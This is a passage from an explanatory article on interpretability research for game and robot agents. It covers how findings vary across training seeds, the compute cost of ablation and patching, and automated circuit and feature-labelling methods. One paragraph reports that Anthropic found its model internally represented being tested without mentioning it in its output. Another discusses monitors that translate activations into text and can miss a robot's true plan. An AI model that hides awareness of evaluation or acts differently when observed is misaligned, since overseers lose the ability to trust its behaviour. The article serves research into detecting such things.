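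The same study also used a feature to select training data, without editing any activations. A block in π0.5 was active on 56 of 81 time steps when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and on none of 25 from successful grasps. The researchers searched the DROID demonstrations for moments when this block was active and excluded the movements around them from the training objective, which removed about 1.4% of it. They then closed the robot's gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the newly trained policy took to reopen it. The average rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds according to the paper's table, or from 1.9 to 14.3 according to its text. In the table, excluding random moments raised it only to 4.3 seconds, and the best of the other selection methods raised it to 5.7. The policy still completed its task in all 20 ordinary trials.

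This prediction about behaviour succeeded without pushing the network into an unusual state. The result shows that the block identifies the demonstrations that teach the robot to recover, but not that the policy uses the block to control when the gripper reopens, since any sufficiently accurate detector of failed grasps could have selected the same demonstrations.

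## Do findings hold for the next agent, and what do they cost?

Researchers found the features that mark a failed grasp in one trained copy of π0.5. Retraining the policy gives different weights and perhaps different features. Whether interpretability scales therefore depends partly on how often an explanation of one network also holds for another seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices), checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training) or architecture. It also depends on how much the work grows with the agent and its tasks.

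### 140 versions of one Minecraft agent

In their 2024 study of VPT, Jucys and colleagues predicted that retrained versions of the agent might treat the villager under the leaves differently. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT for testing this, with over 1,000 checkpoints and tools for analysing them. The researchers gave every version the imitation training that turned VPT into STEVE-1, the agent that follows written instructions. They kept the training settings fixed and varied only the randomness, in a controlled way.

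Some training runs differed only in the last binary digit of one initial weight, which changes a 32-bit weight of 0.5 by about 0.00000006. Other runs differed in every random choice, in both the initial weights and the data. The agents from the single-digit runs varied in behavior nearly as much as those from the fully random runs.

Training can magnify tiny differences because each update depends on the weights left by the one before. A graphics card can cause rounding errors of about 0.00000006 by adding the same numbers in a different order. If a difference of that size grew by 1% per update, it would reach 1 after about 1,700 updates. Reusing a seed therefore does little to keep two training runs the same.

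Several attention heads that researchers had already described in VPT kept their roles after fine-tuning, but how strongly they attended to the same meaningful frame varied a lot between agents and between checkpoints. Every version started from the same VPT and inherited its heads, so the stable roles show that a role can survive fine-tuning, but not that it would reappear if someone trained VPT again from scratch.

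Jucys and colleagues had guessed that attention to key frames helps VPT keep track of its task. If equally capable agents attend to such a frame with very different strengths, strong attention to it probably isn't essential. But STEVE-1 agents only do tasks that last several seconds, so they have less to keep track of than an agent making a pickaxe.

The agents differed most on the villager test. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%, although they were similarly capable on the tasks they had trained for. The rate of roughly 30% for the original VPT therefore describes only that network, and someone who had tested only the first agent might have thought the problem was rare.

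### A thousand agents in a small maze

In 2023, Ramanauskas and Şimşek had already found the same kind of variation in much simpler agents, trained only by reinforcement learning. They returned to the mouse that was trained to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They shrank the maze to 5 by 5 squares, removed its dead ends and redrew the objects in pure colours. This cut training time from about 40 hours on a graphics card to 40 minutes, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and test each on 1,000 new levels.

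Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line instead. Someone who ran only the green-line test might have concluded that agents care about shape.

The explanation they propose is that an agent receives three separate pictures, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

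| Object | In the red picture | In the green picture |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

During training, an agent can find the goal using either the red or the green picture. A red line doesn't appear in the green picture, so an agent that relies on that picture takes the gem instead. But a green line looks exactly like the goal the agent was trained on. An agent that relies on the red picture should do the reverse. When the researchers offered agents a choice between a red and a green line, those with a preference split about evenly.

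If the explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They generally did, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which reliance on a single colour doesn't explain. The study compared only behaviour, but the network's first layer has separate weights for each colour, so examining them would be a fairly direct check of the explanation.

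In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Exactly one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If 1 agent in 500 has some such quirk, the chance of finding at least one case among $n$ agents is

$$
1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n,
$$

which is 18% for 100 agents and 64% for 512. It takes about 1,500 agents to reach 95%. For a large robot policy, nobody is going to train that many.

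### What a single network can establish

A study of one network can show that something is possible. One Sokoban agent with an editable plan is enough to refute the claim that agents without a built-in search algorithm never plan. It can't show how common such plans are, and more episodes with the same agent won't help. Suppose researchers test $m$ agents for $n$ episodes each, the average agent attacks the villager with probability $p$, and the agents' own rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the estimated average is roughly

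$$
\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)}{mn}}.
$$

If $p=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.12$, an invented but plausible value, a thousand episodes with one agent give an error of 12.1 percentage points, nearly all of it from the choice of agent. Testing ten agents for a hundred episodes each takes the same number of episodes and gives an error of 4.1 points.

Explanations of a network's internals have the same weakness, but some parts seem more reliable than others. In Sokoban, box channels and similar extension kernels reappeared in four networks trained from different random starting points. In Heist, the gating pattern appeared in other snapshots, but individual channels changed roles. These results and the attention heads in *MultiSTEVE-1s* suggest that the general kind of mechanism often recurs, but its exact location and strength have to be measured again. An edit depends on both, so someone who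 copies "set channel 55 to +5.5" into a retrained maze network will probably edit a channel that does something else.

The collection of 140 agents would also allow a stricter test of whether an explanation predicts behaviour, which is impossible with only one network. A researcher could relate an internal measurement, such as a head's attention to leaves, to the villager-killing rate in 100 of the agents, then predict the rate in the other 40 from their internals alone.

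### Two and a half million runs for fifteen seconds

Repeating an analysis on many agents multiplies the compute it needs, which was already high for VPT. Zeroing 8,192 attention outputs one at a time over 300 frames (15 seconds of play) took about 2.5 million forward passes (runs of the network on one input). Repeating the experiment on 140 agents would take 344 million passes. Testing every pair of outputs would take about 10 billion passes for one agent, because there are 33.5 million pairs.

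Replaying a recorded clip took less computation than running full episodes. Jucys and colleagues estimate that measuring a change in behaviour would take hundreds or thousands of full episodes per ablation. At 100 fifteen-minute episodes per ablation, testing all 8,192 outputs would take about 23 years of processor time.

Computing the mouse's complete policy for one maze and cheese position takes 337 passes. Repeating this for all 128 channels, ablating one at a time, would take 43,136 passes, less than 2% of the number for the VPT clip, and the maze network is also about 70 times smaller. The maze study mostly required human attention, because Mini and colleagues picked out the eleven cheese channels by eye. The table shows what each study required most, although its rows are in different units.

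| Study | Work done | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | 128 channels inspected by eye | One layer of one maze network |
| Jucys and colleagues | 2.5 million forward passes | 15 seconds of one Minecraft agent |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Over 1,000 training runs and 10 million episodes | Behaviour in one small maze |
| Grant and colleagues | Over 420,000 rollouts and 520 SAEs | Six robot policies on four benchmarks |

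The robot study by Grant and colleagues averages about 70,000 rollouts per policy, and the policy runs many times in each one. The researchers used eight data-centre graphics cards and three high-end consumer ones. Much of the computation went into running the policies with edited activations. Tests on recorded data would have needed less, but they would not have shown that some SAEs reconstructed activations almost perfectly and still stopped the robot from working.

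### What automation can take over

Jucys and colleagues acknowledge that their manual approach would not scale if an agent's mechanisms change unpredictably during training. Developers would then need methods that run automatically after every significant update.

Of the resources these methods need, forward passes are the easiest to reduce. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes attribution patching as a response to the amount of compute ordinary patching takes. For the VPT clip, it would need about 900 passes instead of 2.5 million. This saving is useful only if the estimates are accurate, as they were for GR00T but not for π0.5. For VPT, researchers would also have to score log odds instead of probabilities, because otherwise every component would appear unimportant whenever the agent gave its action a probability near 1.

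Automated circuit discovery searches for a circuit, a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the process as starting with all the connections between components, scoring them, keeping a small subset and checking that subset by patching or ablation. One well-known method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and needs a separate forward pass for every connection. VPT has 1,536 possible connections from an attention head to one in a later layer. Testing these on all 300 frames would take 460,800 passes, and identifying which earlier frame the information came from would take more.

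Faster versions use gradients to score all the connections at once. On one language-model task, these scores explained only about 27% of the variation in the real patching effects ($R^2\approx0.27$). The fast method still recovered circuits better than ACDC, because its scores only have to rank the connections roughly correctly.

Researchers developed these methods on language models, where a typical test has a fixed sentence and one correct next word. In the robot studies, they have used attribution patching to score layers and tokens, which is only the first step towards finding a circuit. An attack on a villager lasts for seconds, and a circuit that explains the decision to punch in frame 20 might not explain the decision in frame 200. A researcher would have to choose a measure that covers the whole attack, or find circuits for many frames and compare them. They would also have to work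 out what the circuit does. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies such methods to a language model that isn't a transformer, says their major downside is that they don't yet assign interpretations to the components they find.

SAEs have had much more testing on agents, and researchers have partly automated the labelling of their features. Grant and colleagues compare tasks that involve a concept, such as "bowl", with tasks that don't. They score each feature $f$ by

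$$
\text{score}_f=d_f\times\text{freq}_f,
$$

where $d_f$ is the difference in the feature's average activation between the two groups of tasks, measured in standard deviations, and $\text{freq}_f$ is the share of samples in which it is among the most active features. This process found features for 79 concepts across the five VLAs.

The score favours common features over specific ones. A feature with a difference of 2 that is active in 5% of samples scores 0.1, while one with a difference of only 0.5 that is active in 60% scores 0.3. Tan and colleagues instead required each feature in their sorting agent to be right most of the time when it was active, which rewards precision. Neither method can distinguish things that always occur together. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its position vary together in training, so a "bowl" feature may respond to the place where the bowl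 usually stands. Someone would have to move the bowl to find this out, because an automatic label would not show it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses SAEs to detect when a robot policy is failing and explain why, another job that would otherwise take a person's time.

A language model can also write the labels. It is usually given examples that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description, which is then tested on whether it predicts when the feature is active. For a game agent, the examples would be video clips or game states, and the labelling model would have to recognise what matters in them.

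In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words, without a list of features, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information, although the training doesn't require it to be true or readable. Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

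Both halves of this system start out as copies of the model under study. A copy of the maze network can't write a sentence, so the method doesn't carry over directly to that network. The method might work on the backbone of a VLA, which began as a model of images and text. But π0.5 turns a goal into a movement in its action expert, which has no vocabulary to start from.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

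Interpretability tools are most advanced for language models, but even there some of the largest teams have stopped putting complete explanations first. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

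Cost is only part of the reason. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but much of the argument is about new needs. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which its models behaved badly, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

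This is only indirect evidence about game and robot agents. The maze mouse never wrote out its reasoning, so it has no written reasoning that could become less informative. It is also tiny compared with a frontier language model. Taufeeque and colleagues could label most of the channels in a Sokoban network and trace how they build a plan, even though doing this for a frontier language model is difficult. The evidence is more relevant to large VLAs, whose backbones resemble the models that Anthropic studies. But a monitor that translates a backbone's activations into text could report that the robot is reaching for the cup and miss that the planned movement leads to where the cup used to be.

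Cammarata, who also worked on the CoinRun study, is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons can be understood directly, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers had blamed the wrong thing for the unreadable ones. The main example is InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. If the same is true of agents, a better architecture would remove some of the difficulty of interpreting their later layers.

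### Changing one thing at a time

The Inception comparison is informative because only the architecture changed. Comparisons between agents seldom isolate one difference like this. The policies that Grant and colleagues tested share benchmarks, but they range from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and generate movements in four ways. When an SAE works on one policy and fails on another, any of these differences could be the reason.

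A few studies come closer. Bush and colleagues kept the same game, Sokoban, but varied the network. They could still read and edit the agents' plans, though in different layers. Wijmans and colleagues kept the same navigation task but gave some agents a depth camera. They had found floor plans in the memories of blind agents, but did not find them convincingly in the agents with cameras. The change of modality clearly affected the finding, although the camera also let the agents solve the task in another way.

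Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared Atari agents that differed only in how their convolutional layers were trained. These layers feed a layer of 64 neurons. In Pong, 55 to 64 of those neurons were active when the convolutional layers learned along with the rest of the network, but only 1 to 3 were active when Norton left the convolutional layers at their random starting values. Training alone can therefore change how many neurons a researcher has to explain.

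Removing the active neurons reduced the agents to random play, which Norton takes as proof that those neurons are necessary. This result is almost guaranteed, because if the other neurons are silent, removing the active ones stops all information about the game from getting past the layer. Results also varied by seed. In a version of Pong with some randomness in the actions, three agents with frozen image layers and identical settings had 5, 7 and 11 active neurons. The agent with 5 levelled off at a score of +14, while the other two reached +18.4 and +18.7.

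A direct test of viewpoint would train the same network on the same mazes, once with the picture from above and once through the mouse's eyes, and apply the same edit to both groups. Because seeds differ, each group needs several agents. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$, the number per group is about

$$
m\approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.
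$$

If the edit's success rate varies between agents with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between views takes 23 agents per view. At 40 minutes each, as in the small maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, training all 46 would take about 31 hours on one graphics card. At 40 hours each, as in the original maze, it would take 1,840 hours. The first-person agents would probably need longer, and both groups would need a memory so that their networks matched.
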